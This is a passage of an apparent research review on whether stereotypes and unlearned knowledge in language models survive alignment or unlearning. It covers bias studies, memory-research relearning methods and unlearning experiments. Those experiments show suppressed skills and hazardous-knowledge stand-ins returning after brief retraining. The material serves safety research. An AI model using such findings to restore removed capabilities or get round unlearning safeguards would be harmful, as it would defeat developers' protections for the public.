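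Researchers still disagree about how to interpret results like those of Han, Olson and Fazio (2006). Participants learned that one unfamiliar object was good and another bad, then watched a video of children who preferred the bad one. They called the children's answers silly, but their test scores still shifted in the children's direction. Han, Olson and Fazio concluded that the scores were contaminated by information that was not part of the participants' attitudes. Nosek and Hansen answer that an association belongs to a person if it is in their mind and can influence what they think, feel and do. On their view, people disown associations when they reflect, and the mind does not store some associations as "mine" and others as "not mine".

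The dispute therefore gives little support to the idea that knowledge and attitudes are stored separately. The remaining difference is in how an association is used, specifically whether it affects someone's judgement when nobody has asked them to report it. Researchers can test that in a model.

### Asking a model to report and asking it to decide

A test can have a model report a stereotype, such as what many managers believe about older workers and software, or make a decision, such as which of two applicants should run a software project. The never-trained control should report the stereotype accurately and still choose between the applicants without favoring either because of age.

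Kazi, Inani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models*, compared two tasks close to these. They gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice items from two standard bias datasets. In one version, the model had to say which option was a stereotype. In the other, the prompt didn't mention stereotypes, and the model just had to choose an option. In all 13 categories, it picked the stereotyped option more often when asked to identify it. For race in one dataset, the figures were 82% and 41%. So the model could recognise many stereotypes that it did not choose by default. This is weak evidence, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and the paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the second prompt. Choosing a sentence is also quite different from making a decision about a person.

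### A model that pairs "black" with guilt

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared the pretrained version of Llama 3 70B with the version Meta aligned. Both had the same pretraining, so any difference came from the later training. The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts about the words "black" and "white", keeping length and wording as similar as they could. In the explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In the implicit prompts, they asked it to pair the words itself.

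| Prompt | Unbiased result | Pretrained model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a given pairing (explicit) | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pair the words (implicit) | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the open agreement and made the indirect bias much stronger. But "black" and "white" are also colours. When Sun and colleagues added a prefix making clear that the words meant colours, the aligned model's indirect bias was 93.6%, almost the same as without the prefix. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, it fell to 38.5%, slightly below the unbiased level.

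Sun and colleagues looked for the reason inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the internal activity that the words produced in the pairing prompts into a new question, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. In the aligned model, this pushed the answer towards colour about as much as activity from prompts openly about colour did. In the pretrained model, it did not strongly favour either answer. They conclude that the aligned model fails to recognise race in ambiguous prompts, so its safety training does not take effect. In support, they report that fine-tuning the smaller model on 431 examples that treated the two words as racial terms reduced its implicit bias from 97.3% to 42.4%.

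The experiment shows that an association can survive alignment and even grow stronger, but it is less clear that the association concerns Black people. English uses "black" for many bad things not directly connected with race, such as black marks and blackmail. A model that had learned this colour symbolism but had no racial attitude could show the same pattern, with strong bias for colours and ambiguous words and none for names. A model with a racial attitude could also show it if its safety training takes effect only when a name appears. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial, which is a reasonable way to judge harm to readers but cannot distinguish between these two kinds of model.

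The fine-tuning result does not settle this either. Sun and colleagues quote only one training answer in full, and it describes disparities in enforcement and corporate bias. If other answers were similar, the training may have taught the model to avoid biased pairings as well as to think of race. The smaller model also agreed with 61.1% of the explicit pairings before this fine-tuning, so it lacked the contrast between explicit and implicit bias that the researchers were using it to explain.

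### Indirect tests that ask for a report

*Redirected, Not Removed* is a much larger study, covering seven models, nine kinds of bias and about 45,000 prompts. Its prompts and the scores for each task only partly fit its main claim, that stereotypes persist mainly on tasks that don't look like bias tests. The table below gives the lowest and highest scores among the seven models, where a score is the share of answered prompts that received the stereotyped answer.

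| Task | What the prompt asks | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Decision making | Which of two people should get a role or a benefit | 0.91–1.00 |
| Plausibility | Which of two sentences makes more sense | 0.16–0.82 |
| Fill in the blank | Which group best fits a description | 0.99–1.00 |
| Association test | Which of two people gets which role, "based on common societal perceptions" | 0.07–0.98 |
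| Sentence completion | How a sentence about a group member ends, with a required positive or negative tone | 0.57–0.99 |

The study classes decision making and plausibility as explicit tasks, and the other three, plus story continuation, as implicit. Four of the seven models scored higher on average on the explicit tasks. The largest gap the study highlights also runs against its main claim, with GPT-5.4-mini scoring 1.00 on open decisions and 0.57 on sentence completion.

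Several of the implicit tasks prompt the models to report what a society believes. One prompt describes a person who "was considered pure and sacred" and offers a list of Indian castes. The stereotyped answer, Brahmin, also accurately reflects how the caste system ranks people, and a historian who despised that system would choose it too. The association test explicitly requests common perceptions. High scores on these tasks mainly show that the models know the stereotypes.

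The plausibility task always puts the sentence about the disadvantaged group first, so a model that tends to choose the second sentence would get a low score whatever its attitude. This tendency could account for part of Claude Haiku 4.5's score of 0.16, the lowest on this task.

The decision task provides the best evidence that models use the stereotypes. In one prompt, two people of different castes arrive at a feast, and the model is asked which should sit and eat with the village elders. The models refused an average of 16.1% of the decision prompts, and when they answered, they nearly always favoured the higher-status group. The authors think an ideal model would refuse these questions. Still, a model that consistently gives the seat to the higher caste is using the stereotype to make a decision, on a task that looks like a bias test.

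### Retained attitudes or default associations?

Neither study shows that a suppressed attitude persists in hidden form. *Aligned but Blind* finds a hidden association, but it may concern colours. *Redirected, Not Removed* finds that models clearly use stereotypes, but mostly openly, in ways that safety training had apparently never removed. It also tested only finished models, so it cannot show what they were like before alignment. The more cautious reading is that models keep many associations from pretraining and rely on them by default, unless something in the prompt triggers a refusal or a more careful answer.

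Someone could object that holding an attitude is nothing more than relying on an association by default. On this view, a text predictor has associations that affect its output in some contexts and not in others, and there is no further fact about which of them it really holds. A request for a report and a request for a decision are just two such contexts. Nosek and Hansen make a similar argument about people, and it seems to apply even more easily to models. Devine's less prejudiced students had their own beliefs to set against the stereotype, and it is hard to say what a model would have in place of those beliefs.

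The opposing view is that a model holds an attitude when it uses the stereotype across many decisions without any cue to report it. Attributing an attitude is then useful because it predicts decisions that nobody has tested yet. Suppose a model favours younger people when it hires, allocates training budgets and writes references. Saying that it holds an ageist attitude predicts that it will also favour them in promotions, whereas a list of the contexts tested so far does not. A model that only completes sentences in a stereotyped way, and decides evenly everywhere else, would know the stereotype without holding the attitude.

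Defenders of this second view have to say how many decisions are enough, and any exact number would be arbitrary. They also have to account for Devine's second study, in which knowing the stereotype appeared to affect the judgement of people who rejected it. Both problems are less serious if attitudes come in degrees. A model that favours the young in nine kinds of decision out of ten would then hold the attitude more fully than one that favours them in only two.

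The second view is more useful for a rebound study because it separates two things that researchers can measure independently. But the question of recovery or relearning also makes sense on the first view, because a suppressed model and a never-trained control may differ in how many contexts bring out the stereotype and in how quickly further training adds more such contexts.

### What to measure before and after retraining

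A rebound study needs at least one test of knowledge and several tests of use. The suppressed model and the control both need to take these tests before and after retraining. In the hiring example, the models would describe what people commonly say about older workers as the knowledge test. The questions should cover details as well as the general idea, to check that the two models start with the same knowledge.

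The tests of use should cover several kinds of decision, including some unlike the retraining data, and none should mention what society or most employers think. Half of the prompts should list the younger person first, so that a habit of choosing the first option cancels out. Some should state the applicants' ages, and others should only imply them, for example through graduation dates. The *Aligned but Blind* results show that implied cues need their own check, because a graduation date also reveals how recent someone's training is, and a model might respond to that rather than to age. Adding a recent qualification to both applications would help separate the effect of age from that of recent training.

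Researchers should record refusals separately and test flattering judgements as well as insulting ones. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, models refused 8.7% of the fill-in-the-blank prompts that attached negative descriptions to a caste, but 1.0% of those that attached positive ones. A test that uses only insults could therefore miss a preference that the model still expresses through praise.

Different combinations of results then call for different explanations:

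| Change after retraining | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Refusals fall, and the decisions the model does make stay even | The model has stopped declining, with no sign of the attitude |
| Knowledge stays the same, and decisions become biased | The model now uses what it already knew, through recovery or relearning |
| Knowledge and biased decisions both increase | The model may have learned some of the stereotype's content during retraining |

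The second row is the one that needs the control.

The scores before retraining matter just as much. Suppose the suppressed model chooses the younger applicant 50 times out of 100 when the prompt states their ages, but 70 times when it gives only graduation dates, even after the check for recent training. Retraining raises both figures to 80. A study that stated the ages in every prompt would report a rebound of 30 points. With graduation dates, the rise is only 10 points, because much of the bias was already affecting the model's choices before retraining.

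## How did memory research separate recovery from fresh learning?

Someone who quickly relearns a forgotten list may have kept some memory of it, or may just have become better at learning lists. Psychologists, and later the builders of small neural networks, developed several comparisons that distinguish these two explanations.

### Ebbinghaus's savings score

Around 1880 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus began memorising lists of nonsense syllables and measuring how much less work they took the second time. He called the difference savings:

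savings = (effort the first time − effort the second time) / effort the first time

If a learner needs 25 repetitions to learn a list and 20 to relearn it a day later, the savings score is (25 − 20)/25, or 20%. The score can detect a memory even when the learner can't recall anything on the list.

Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated Ebbinghaus’s experiment with Dros as the only subject. Lists that he relearned after 20 minutes took him an average of 1,840 seconds to learn at first and 1,066 seconds to relearn, a saving of 42%. Lists that he relearned after 31 days took 1,684 seconds at first and 1,532 seconds to relearn, a saving of 9%.

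This score can mislead because it compares learners with their own first attempt, and they may have changed since then in ways unrelated to the list. Practice makes people faster at learning any list, so it can produce savings on one they have completely forgotten. Dros learned 33 practice lists beforehand to reduce this effect. During the experiment he got slower, perhaps from fatigue or from interference between lists, and his time per list rose by an average of 2.67 seconds a day. Subtracting 31 days of this slowing, about 83 seconds, from the second learning time raises the saving from 9% to 14%.

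A language model's first attempt is a poor baseline for the same reason. A suppressed model has usually had a lot of other training since it first learned the stereotype, so it may need fewer examples to learn anything by the time someone retrains it.

Very easy material causes a different problem because it can hide retention. If a row of syllables takes one reading to learn the first time and one the second time, savings are zero whether or not the learner remembered it. Similarly, if any model can pick up an attitude from a handful of examples, a model that retained the attitude can't relearn it much faster than a model that never had it.

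### Old word pairs and altered ones

In the 1970s the psychologist Thomas O. Nelson found a better baseline. *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) describes his method. People learned pairs of numbers and nouns, such as 17–QUEEN, and returned later for a recall test. Nelson took the pairs they missed, left some unchanged, and shuffled the numbers and nouns of the rest to make new pairs. People then studied both kinds. They had already seen all the numbers and nouns and had the same practice at learning pairs in both cases, but only the old pairs could benefit from a leftover link between a particular number and noun.

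In 1978 Nelson found savings even for pairs that people had neither recalled nor recognised. Groninger and Groninger thought his procedure might have favoured savings because it used recall in both the original learning and the relearning test. So they trained 35 students until the students could recognise 20 number-noun pairs, and brought them back after two, three or four weeks. In the second recognition test, the students matched all the numbers and nouns on a single sheet, because showing them the correct pairs could have taught them the answers.

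After one more chance to study the pairs, the students recalled these shares of them:

| Result before relearning | Old pairs | Re-paired items |
|---|---|---|
| Neither recalled nor recognised | 38.3% | 25.3% |
| Recognised but not recalled | 60.0% | 27.3% |

Neither general practice nor familiarity with the words explains the 13-point gap in the first row. But part of the gap may come from interference rather than a head start, because a faint memory of 44–BOOK could make 44–CHAIR harder to learn. Adding pairs made of unfamiliar numbers and nouns would help separate faster relearning from this interference.

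It is also unclear exactly what the students had kept. Groninger and Groninger suggest that someone might first have linked 49 to MONEY by thinking of the gold rush of 1849, and that seeing the pair again restored this link. When a suppressed attitude returns quickly in a language model, it is similarly unclear what the model had kept.

*Reward-enhanced encoding improves relearning of forgotten associations* varies the original learning instead. It reports that people relearned forgotten picture locations better if they had first learned them for a reward, even though the relearning offered none. Huang and colleagues used similar logic when they gave language models different amounts of training before reversing it.

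### Memories after decades

Richard Atkinson memorised lists of adjectives in 1954 to run the experiments for his doctorate. Sixty-seven years later, Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues had him learn lists in which half the words followed the old order and half a scrambled one (*Two case studies of very long-term retention*, 2021). He averaged 2.9 correct words on the old order and 1.6 on the scrambled one, although he did not realise that any of the words came from his dissertation. With only one participant, the difference could be chance, and Maxcey and colleagues call the result suggestive.

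Their other case shows why a control with new material is useful. In 1998 and 1999, Denis Cousineau spent 74 sessions searching displays for particular unfamiliar shapes. When he tried again after 22 years, he started at about the speed he had reached in his twelfth session. He then practised with new shapes of the same type, which he had to learn, and still did better than when he first learned the task. If his return had been compared only with his performance in 1998, this general improvement would have looked like memory of the old shapes.

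In *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning*, people adapted their movements, returned to normal and then adapted again. They adapted faster overall the second time, but the part of the adaptation that lasted grew no faster than before. Savings, or faster relearning, can therefore depend on past training without coming from the most durable part of a memory, so they do not measure how much lasting memory remains.

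Psychologists have also used savings to study judgements of people, which are closer to attitudes. *When does the forgetting of trait-implying behaviors affect subsequent person impressions?* describes a method in which participants see faces paired with descriptions of behaviour, then later see the same faces paired with trait words, some of which the behaviour implied. People usually find the implied traits easier to recall than new ones, which suggests that they had already inferred them. But a link between a face and the word "clumsy" does not establish that someone would treat that person as clumsy.

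### Animals that relearn a signal

In conditioning experiments, an animal learns that a signal, such as a tone, predicts food or a mild shock. The experimenter can then present the tone alone until the animal stops responding, a procedure called extinction. When the tone again predicts the outcome, the response often returns faster than it first developed. Napier, Macrae and Kehoe (1992) studied this rapid reacquisition in the reflex that closes a rabbit's third eyelid.

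Comparing a retrained animal with an untrained one does not isolate the effect of remembering the tone, because the untrained animal has also never been in the apparatus, felt the shock or learned that a signal can predict it. An animal that has learned and extinguished a response to a light has all of this experience. If it then learns the tone as fast as the retrained animal relearns it, the fast relearning does not depend on a memory of the tone in particular.

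Reacquisition can also be slow, as Ricker and Bouton (1996) discussed in work on rats and food. Slow reacquisition does not prove that extinction erased the original learning, because an animal that learned during extinction to expect nothing after the tone may need to overcome that expectation before it responds again.

*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* expresses a version of this idea mathematically. During extinction, the surroundings acquire a negative weight that offsets the signal's positive one. If the signal has a weight of 1 and the surroundings have a weight of −0.9, the fear response is 0.1. If both weights halve during a rest, the response falls to 0.05, but if only the negative weight halves, it rises to 0.55. In the second case, fear returns without any further pairing of the signal with the shock, so new learning about the shock cannot explain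 it.

New learning is also an unlikely explanation when a reminder contains the wrong answer but still brings back the right one. Experimenters trained rats to find an escape platform in a pool, then damaged part of the hippocampus, after which the rats showed no memory of the platform's location. Putting the platform in a new place revived the old memory as effectively as putting it in the original place. The experimenters also checked that this reminder could not teach a location by itself.

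### Retraining part of a neural network

Researchers can inspect and reset an artificial neural network, which they cannot do with a student or a rabbit. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a small network on 100 random pairings of ten-digit binary strings. They then trained it on five new pairings, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the original 100, its memory of the other 50 at first improved almost as much. The effect held even when they retrained it on only 10.

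The pairings were random, so learning some of them shouldn't teach the network a rule for answering the rest. Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that a network stores each pairing across many weights. Retraining the network on some pairings pushes those weights back towards their old values, which also helps it answer the others.

They calculated the size of the effect for a simpler network with no hidden layer, meaning no units between its inputs and outputs. In such a network, a small amount of retraining on one pairing improves another by an average of a quarter as much as direct retraining would. If someone retrains 50 pairings, each of them benefits from its own training and from the other 49, while an unretrained pairing benefits only from the 50. The ratio of the two improvements is

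(50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94

With 10 retrained pairings, the same formula gives about 0.77. These figures describe the start of retraining, and the effect weakens as retraining continues. They also depend on the inputs overlapping. If the inputs can be negative as well as positive, random inputs overlap less on average, and retraining one pairing affects another less as the network grows.

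### How unrelated training can bring back an old task

Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, argued that even training on an unrelated task can improve performance on a partly forgotten one. They treat all of a network's weights as a single point in a space with one dimension per weight.

Let A be the point where the network performs the old task perfectly. Forgetting moves the weights to a point B on a sphere of radius r around A. Training on the unrelated task then moves them in a straight line towards C, where the network performs that task perfectly. If this line enters the sphere, the weights initially move closer to A, and performance on the old task improves.

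If C is outside the sphere, the line misses the inside only when B lies on the cap facing C. Suppose C is 1.41 times as far from A as B is. In two dimensions, the cap covers 25% of the circle, so the chance of improvement is 75%. In three, it covers about 15% of the sphere's surface, so the chance is about 85%. As the number of dimensions grows, the cap's share approaches zero and improvement becomes almost certain.

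Forgetting pushed the weights in a particular direction. In a space with many dimensions, an unrelated solution is unlikely to lie far in that direction, so moving the weights towards it usually undoes part of the push.

Harvey and Stone tested this on a network like Hinton and Plaut's. In their first experiment, they disturbed the old task by training the network on five new pairings, then trained it on another five. After one pass through the second set, performance on the old task had improved in 241 of 380 runs (63%). The share dropped below half after the fifth pass. In a second experiment, they disturbed the weights with random noise instead. Performance improved in 248 of 380 runs (65%) after one pass, and the share stayed above half for all 50 passes.

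The theory predicts a much stronger effect than the runs showed. Harvey and Stone attribute the gap to its simplified assumptions, since real training does not follow a straight line and many different weight settings can solve the same task. Their 380 runs also reuse one original solution and 20 sets of pairings, so they are not independent tests. The counts include every improvement, however small.

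Improvement on an old task after unrelated training may have a cause other than recovery, even though the training contains none of the old answers. Geoffrey Hinton suggested to Harvey and Stone that the effect might be related to shrinkage, a statistical effect in which less variable outputs give smaller squared errors. A network that had never learned the old task might benefit from shrinkage too. The biased answers that Bhardwaj and Poria found after training on harmful requests might also have a cause other than recovery.

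### Separating recovery from generalization

Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, retrained networks on some of the items the networks had once learned and looked for improvement on the rest. They called this improvement recovery if it depended on the original learning, and generalization if it would have happened anyway. Rebound studies need almost exactly this distinction. Atkins and Murre argued that earlier explanations had not drawn it properly.

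Researchers tested whether a network was returning to its old state by treating all its weights as one long list of numbers and measuring how similar this list was to the one from just after the original learning. Across different learning conditions, the networks that recovered more also had weights that moved further back towards their old values. Only networks with hidden units showed recovery without generalization.

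This method gives evidence about the cause of the improvement as well as its speed. It also suggests a test for language models. A developer who has kept the original weights can check whether retraining moves the suppressed model's weights back towards them. If it doesn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because large models with very different weights can behave the same way.

In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) analyzed a simple network with no hidden layer. They assumed that the network had at least as many weights as items to learn, and that random changes to its weights had caused the forgetting. They proved that relearning some of the items then improves performance on the others more often than not. With two weights and two items, this happens 68% of the time. The probability approaches 100% as the network grows, provided that the numbers of relearned and remaining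 items grow in proportion to the number of weights.

They also calculated that in a network with 100 weights and 100 items, relearning 50 items removes, on average, about half of the error on the other 50. Spare weights reduce the benefit. Relearning 90 of 100 items removes about 90% of the error on the remaining ten if the network has 100 weights, but only 9% if it has 1,000.

As a control, Stone and Jupp considered a network that learns new items instead of relearning some of its old ones. They proved that the expected improvement on the other old items is generally smaller than after relearning, and never greater. An experiment in which people learned a scrambled keyboard used a similar control. Relearning some letter positions helped participants remember other positions more than learning new material did.

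Their result concerns items that do not teach a common rule. Training on many examples of one smooth pattern would improve performance on further examples even in a network that had never learned the pattern. A stereotype is more like such a pattern than like a set of random pairings. A model that learns to prefer younger applicants for software jobs could easily extend that preference to other jobs. The never-trained control therefore matters even more for attitudes than for unrelated facts.

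### When a remaining memory fails the test

The effect of relearning also depends on how the forgetting happens. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (2008), Stone and Jupp repeated their earlier analysis but shrank every weight towards zero instead of adding random changes. Relearning some items now made performance on the others worse on average.

A small calculation shows why. Take a network with one output and two items, and let their inputs have length 1. Let c measure how much the inputs overlap, and let e₁ and e₂ be the errors after forgetting. Retraining on item 2 until its error is zero also changes the answer to item 1:

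new error on item 1 = e₁ − c × e₂

If random changes to the weights caused the forgetting, both errors come from the same changes, so overlapping inputs tend to produce errors in the same direction. With c = 0.5, subtracting half of e₂ usually reduces the error on item 1, and the average squared error on that item falls by c², or 25%.

If the weights shrank instead, each error is a fixed fraction of the correct answer to that item. When the correct answers are random and independent of each other, so are the errors. Subtracting half of e₂ then pushes e₁ in the wrong direction as often as the right one, and the average squared error rises by 25%. The rise is the same whether the weights have shrunk to zero, which leaves an untrained network, or have only halved, which leaves much of the original learning.

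A held-out test can therefore be negative even when much of the memory remains. Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, found that the result also depends on where the damage occurs. He trained a network to connect 40 written words with their meanings, then removed connections until it read only about 20% correctly. After damage to the part that refined the meanings, retraining on half the words raised performance on the other half to 68%. After damage near the written input, the untrained half did not improve, although the network had originally learned all the words equally well.

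Some of the improvement in Plaut's first case may be generalization, because words with similar meanings need similar corrections. Still, the contrast between the two cases suggests that the same suppressed attitude could return in untrained tasks after one suppression method and not after another, depending on which parts of the model each method changed.

Human memory may also work differently from these networks. *What happens when we relearn part of what we previously knew?* (Atkins, 2001) compared networks trained to perform well on a whole set of items with models that add each memory separately. The networks predict that relearning some items improves memory for the rest, and the other models predict that it harms it. A new study broadly supported the second prediction, in contrast to the keyboard experiment. Language models learn by adjusting shared weights to reduce their errors,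 so results from the networks are probably a better guide to them.

### Controls for a suppressed model

Most of the comparisons from memory research have a version that suits language models:

| Comparison | What it rules out | Version for a suppressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled old pairs | General practice, or familiarity with the separate parts | Teach the same groups and traits in different combinations |
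| Entirely new material | A general gain in learning speed | Teach a comparison attitude that the model never held |
| An untrained learner | The possibility that anyone would learn this fast | Retrain a never-trained control |
| A learner with a different extinguished response | General effects of learning and then stopping a response | Retrain a model that learned a different attitude and then had it suppressed |
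| New items in place of relearning | General effects of further training on the untouched items | Train on unrelated material, then test the suppressed attitude |
| A reminder without the right answer | Learning the answer from the reminder | Use prompts or training that contain no example of the attitude |

These comparisons need careful matching because a comparison attitude may be harder to learn than the suppressed one, for example if the model has learned less about it. Randomly assigning each attitude to be suppressed in some models and new in others would spread such differences evenly.

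The first four comparisons can also divide a head start into parts. In the hiring example, suppose the never-trained control needs 400 examples before it chooses the younger applicant 80 times out of 100. A model with a suppressed attitude towards foreigners needs 350, and the model with a suppressed attitude towards older workers needs 200, which is a head start of 200 examples over the control. If all three began with the same knowledge of ageist stereotypes, about 50 of those 200 come from having learned and suppressed some attitude, and the other 150 come from something specific to age. A researcher who compared the suppressed model only with the never-trained control would have attributed all 200 to its old attitude towards older workers.

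## Does a suppressed model relearn faster than one that never learned?

In studies of facts and skills, researchers have retrained a suppressed model and a control that never learned the material, using the same data for both, and measured how much training each one needs. Most experiments on attitudes lack this comparison. In the cleanest of the fact and skill experiments, the suppressed model learns much faster than the control, which shows that recovery does happen. In others it learns more slowly, but that doesn't prove that the model had lost everything.

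### Relearn time and the Anamnesis Index

Relearn time is the amount of training a suppressed model needs before it does as well on the forgotten material as the original model did. In their survey of the field, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain that a short relearn time suggests the model kept some of the information. But "short" needs a standard, just as it did for Ebbinghaus's lists. The Anamnesis Index (anamnesis is Greek for recollection) uses the never-trained control:

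Anamnesis Index = relearn time of the suppressed model / relearn time of the control

An index near 1 means the suppressed model had no head start, so the unlearning seems to have worked. If the index is far below 1, some of what the model had learned was still there.

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of four-option chemistry questions correctly. After suppression, it and a control model that never read any chemistry both get 25%, the score expected from guessing. The target is 95% of the original accuracy, or 76%. If the suppressed model reaches the target after 60 batches of training examples and the control after 300, the index is 60/300, or 0.2.

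Subtracting the index from 1 gives a kind of savings score, so an index of 0.2 means savings of 80%. The baseline is a different model's first attempt at learning instead of the learner's own. In the hiring example, if the suppressed model needs 200 examples, the index is 0.1 when the control needs 2,000 and 0.5 when the control needs 400.

The 5% margin matters because an unlearned model can regain most of its accuracy quickly and then take a long time to regain the last few points. For example, a second suppressed model might reach 76% after 20 batches but 80% only after 900, while the control takes 300 batches to reach 76% and 400 to reach 80%. The index would be 2.25 with a target of 80%, which would make it seem that nothing was left, but 0.07 with a target of 76%.

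In their survey, Li and colleagues rate relearn time as easy to understand but weak as a test. They also warn that an index well above 1 can mean the unlearning changed the weights far more than it needed to. Several of the results below have an index well above 1.

### Two models with the same outputs and different pasts

A suppressed model and a control usually behave a little differently before retraining, so a gap in relearning time could just mean that one of them started ahead. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove that initial difference.

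They pretrained a small language model of 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They also pretrained a control model of the same design on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control until the two gave almost the same probabilities to every possible next token, on Korean text as well as English. After this training, the bilingual model handled Korean as badly as the control did.

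A third model started from random weights and learned to copy the control in the same way. Lee and colleagues then retrained all three on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights.

The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the control did. The copy that had started from random weights was about as slow as the control. A second version of the experiment gave the same result for arithmetic. The original model had practised all four operations, the control had practised only addition and subtraction, and the retraining taught multiplication and division. In both versions, the models ranked in the same order at every learning rate.

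This is the clearest evidence that recovery exists. The models had the same design and nearly identical outputs when retraining began, so neither can explain the gap. Copying can't explain it either, since the random-weight copy went through the same process. The remaining explanation is the history of the weights. Something from the original learning of Korean had survived in them, although it no longer visibly affected the model's output.

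The control model, which had never learned multiplication or division, also reached about 50% accuracy on them under the strongest retraining, with the best of nine learning rates. Someone who ran a relearning test on this model without a control would have wrongly concluded that it had the skill all along. Some of the suppressed model's improvement was therefore ordinary learning, and only the difference between the two models is evidence of recovery.

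The control had read no Korean at all, so it resembles the model in the toy calculation that has neither endorsement nor knowledge. This is the right control for a language, because the suppression was meant to remove knowledge of Korean, but it would be the wrong one for an attitude. The experiment shows that a trace can survive behind perfectly matched outputs, but not that an attitude can survive separately from knowledge of the stereotype.

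### Is the head start specific to what was lost?

In the Korean experiment, the original model had also been trained on twice as much text as the control, in two languages rather than one, so it might have learned any new language faster. This objection applies less to the arithmetic version, because the control was trained on extra English text in place of the missing problems, for the same number of steps as the original. But practice at four operations might still help with mathematics in general.

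*Lost but not erased* (2026) includes the control needed to answer this question. Its speech models first learned German and then switched to another language, much as an adopted child might. When they later relearned German, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never been exposed to it, and in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had switched from a third language.

These two figures mean that if a model with no German needs 1,000 steps, the one that lost German needs 857 and the one that lost a different language needs about 983. Having lost any language saves about 17 steps, and having lost German in particular saves about 126 more, so almost 90% of the head start is specific to German.

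The index here is 0.86, a modest head start compared with the invented examples above. However, the models lost their German as a side effect of learning something else, and deliberate suppression might leave either more or less behind.

### Moving a model's behaviour into fresh weights

The random-weight copy's slow relearning also suggests a remedy. If the hidden trace is in the old weights, training a fresh model to imitate a suppressed one should pass on the visible behaviour but not the trace. This is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models.

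Lee and colleagues tried distillation with three standard unlearning methods. The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they had imitated, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation worked less well when the unlearning had gone badly. It slowed relearning least for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on unwanted material. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method.

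They then tried a partial version, which damages the old weights instead of discarding them:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

Here α runs from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which replaces its weights completely, and β sets the size of the noise. After the damage, the model is trained to imitate the undamaged version until it has regained at least 95% of the performance it was supposed to keep, or has gone through the whole training set once. Higher values of α made relearning slower. The effect was already noticeable at an α of 0.2 for Korean, but only at about 0.55 for arithmetic.

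This pattern supports the recovery explanation, because the head start shrinks as fewer of the old weights remain. The damaged models also needed more repair training, which may account for part of the slowing. But the fully fresh copies relearned about as slowly as the control, which suggests that repair training alone does not slow relearning much.

### Biology knowledge in a larger model

Models with 100 million weights are tiny by current standards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights. They filtered the pretraining data to keep the models from learning certain biological knowledge, a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. A program flagged every document with at least two blocklisted terms. The strong filter removed all of these documents, about 8% of the pretraining set. A weaker filter kept some of them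 in the last phase of pretraining, using a trained classifier to choose which.

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. The filtered models resisted this retraining far better than suppressed models, which had been trained on all the text and then given circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes unwanted material. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering withstood over ten times as much retraining as methods applied after pretraining.

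The most telling result comes from retraining the models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biology instead. In the models with circuit breaking, the suppressed knowledge came back quickly. The Wikipedia text could not have taught them the answers to the biology questions, so they must have had the answers already. The filtered models, which had never read the biology material, did not improve, so Wikipedia text does not raise scores on this test in general. Memory researchers used the same logic when they reminded rats of an escape platform by showing it in the wrong place, which could not have taught the rats the right one.

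The filtered models could still answer well when the prompt included a passage with the relevant facts, so they lacked the facts themselves rather than the ability to use them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works less well against tendencies such as toxicity, which need no precise knowledge. Attitudes may be more like these tendencies than like factual knowledge.

The experiment is an imperfect measure of relearn time. The retraining used a single learning rate, and a better-tuned attempt might have succeeded sooner. The filter was also deliberately overbroad, so the controls missed some harmless biology along with the target material, which could have slowed their learning.

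### When the suppressed model is slower than the control

In the results so far, the suppressed model had a head start, but Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, found both a head start and its opposite, depending on the images. They used image-generating models. One had learned handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and they made it stop drawing the digit 1. Another had learned celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset, and they made it stop drawing men. The controls were trained without the 1s or without the men. They then trained each model for 50 steps on 20 of the missing images.

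Mandal and Gottwald divided how much of the unwanted output returned in this fixed amount of training by how much appeared in the control. A ratio above 1 indicates a head start, so the measure runs in the opposite direction to the Anamnesis Index.

| Unlearning method | Digit 1 (MNIST) | Male faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | not tested |
| Gradient ascent alternating with normal training | 0.315 | not tested |
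| An earlier method for image models | 0.261 | 1.443 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.288 | 1.329 |
| UNO | 0.270 | 1.357 |
| UNO-S | 0.288 | 1.529 |
| Never-trained control | 1 | 1 |

Every suppressed model regained more than the control learned on faces, but less than a third as much as the control on digits. Mandal and Gottwald take the digit result as a sign that the model had really unlearned the 1s.

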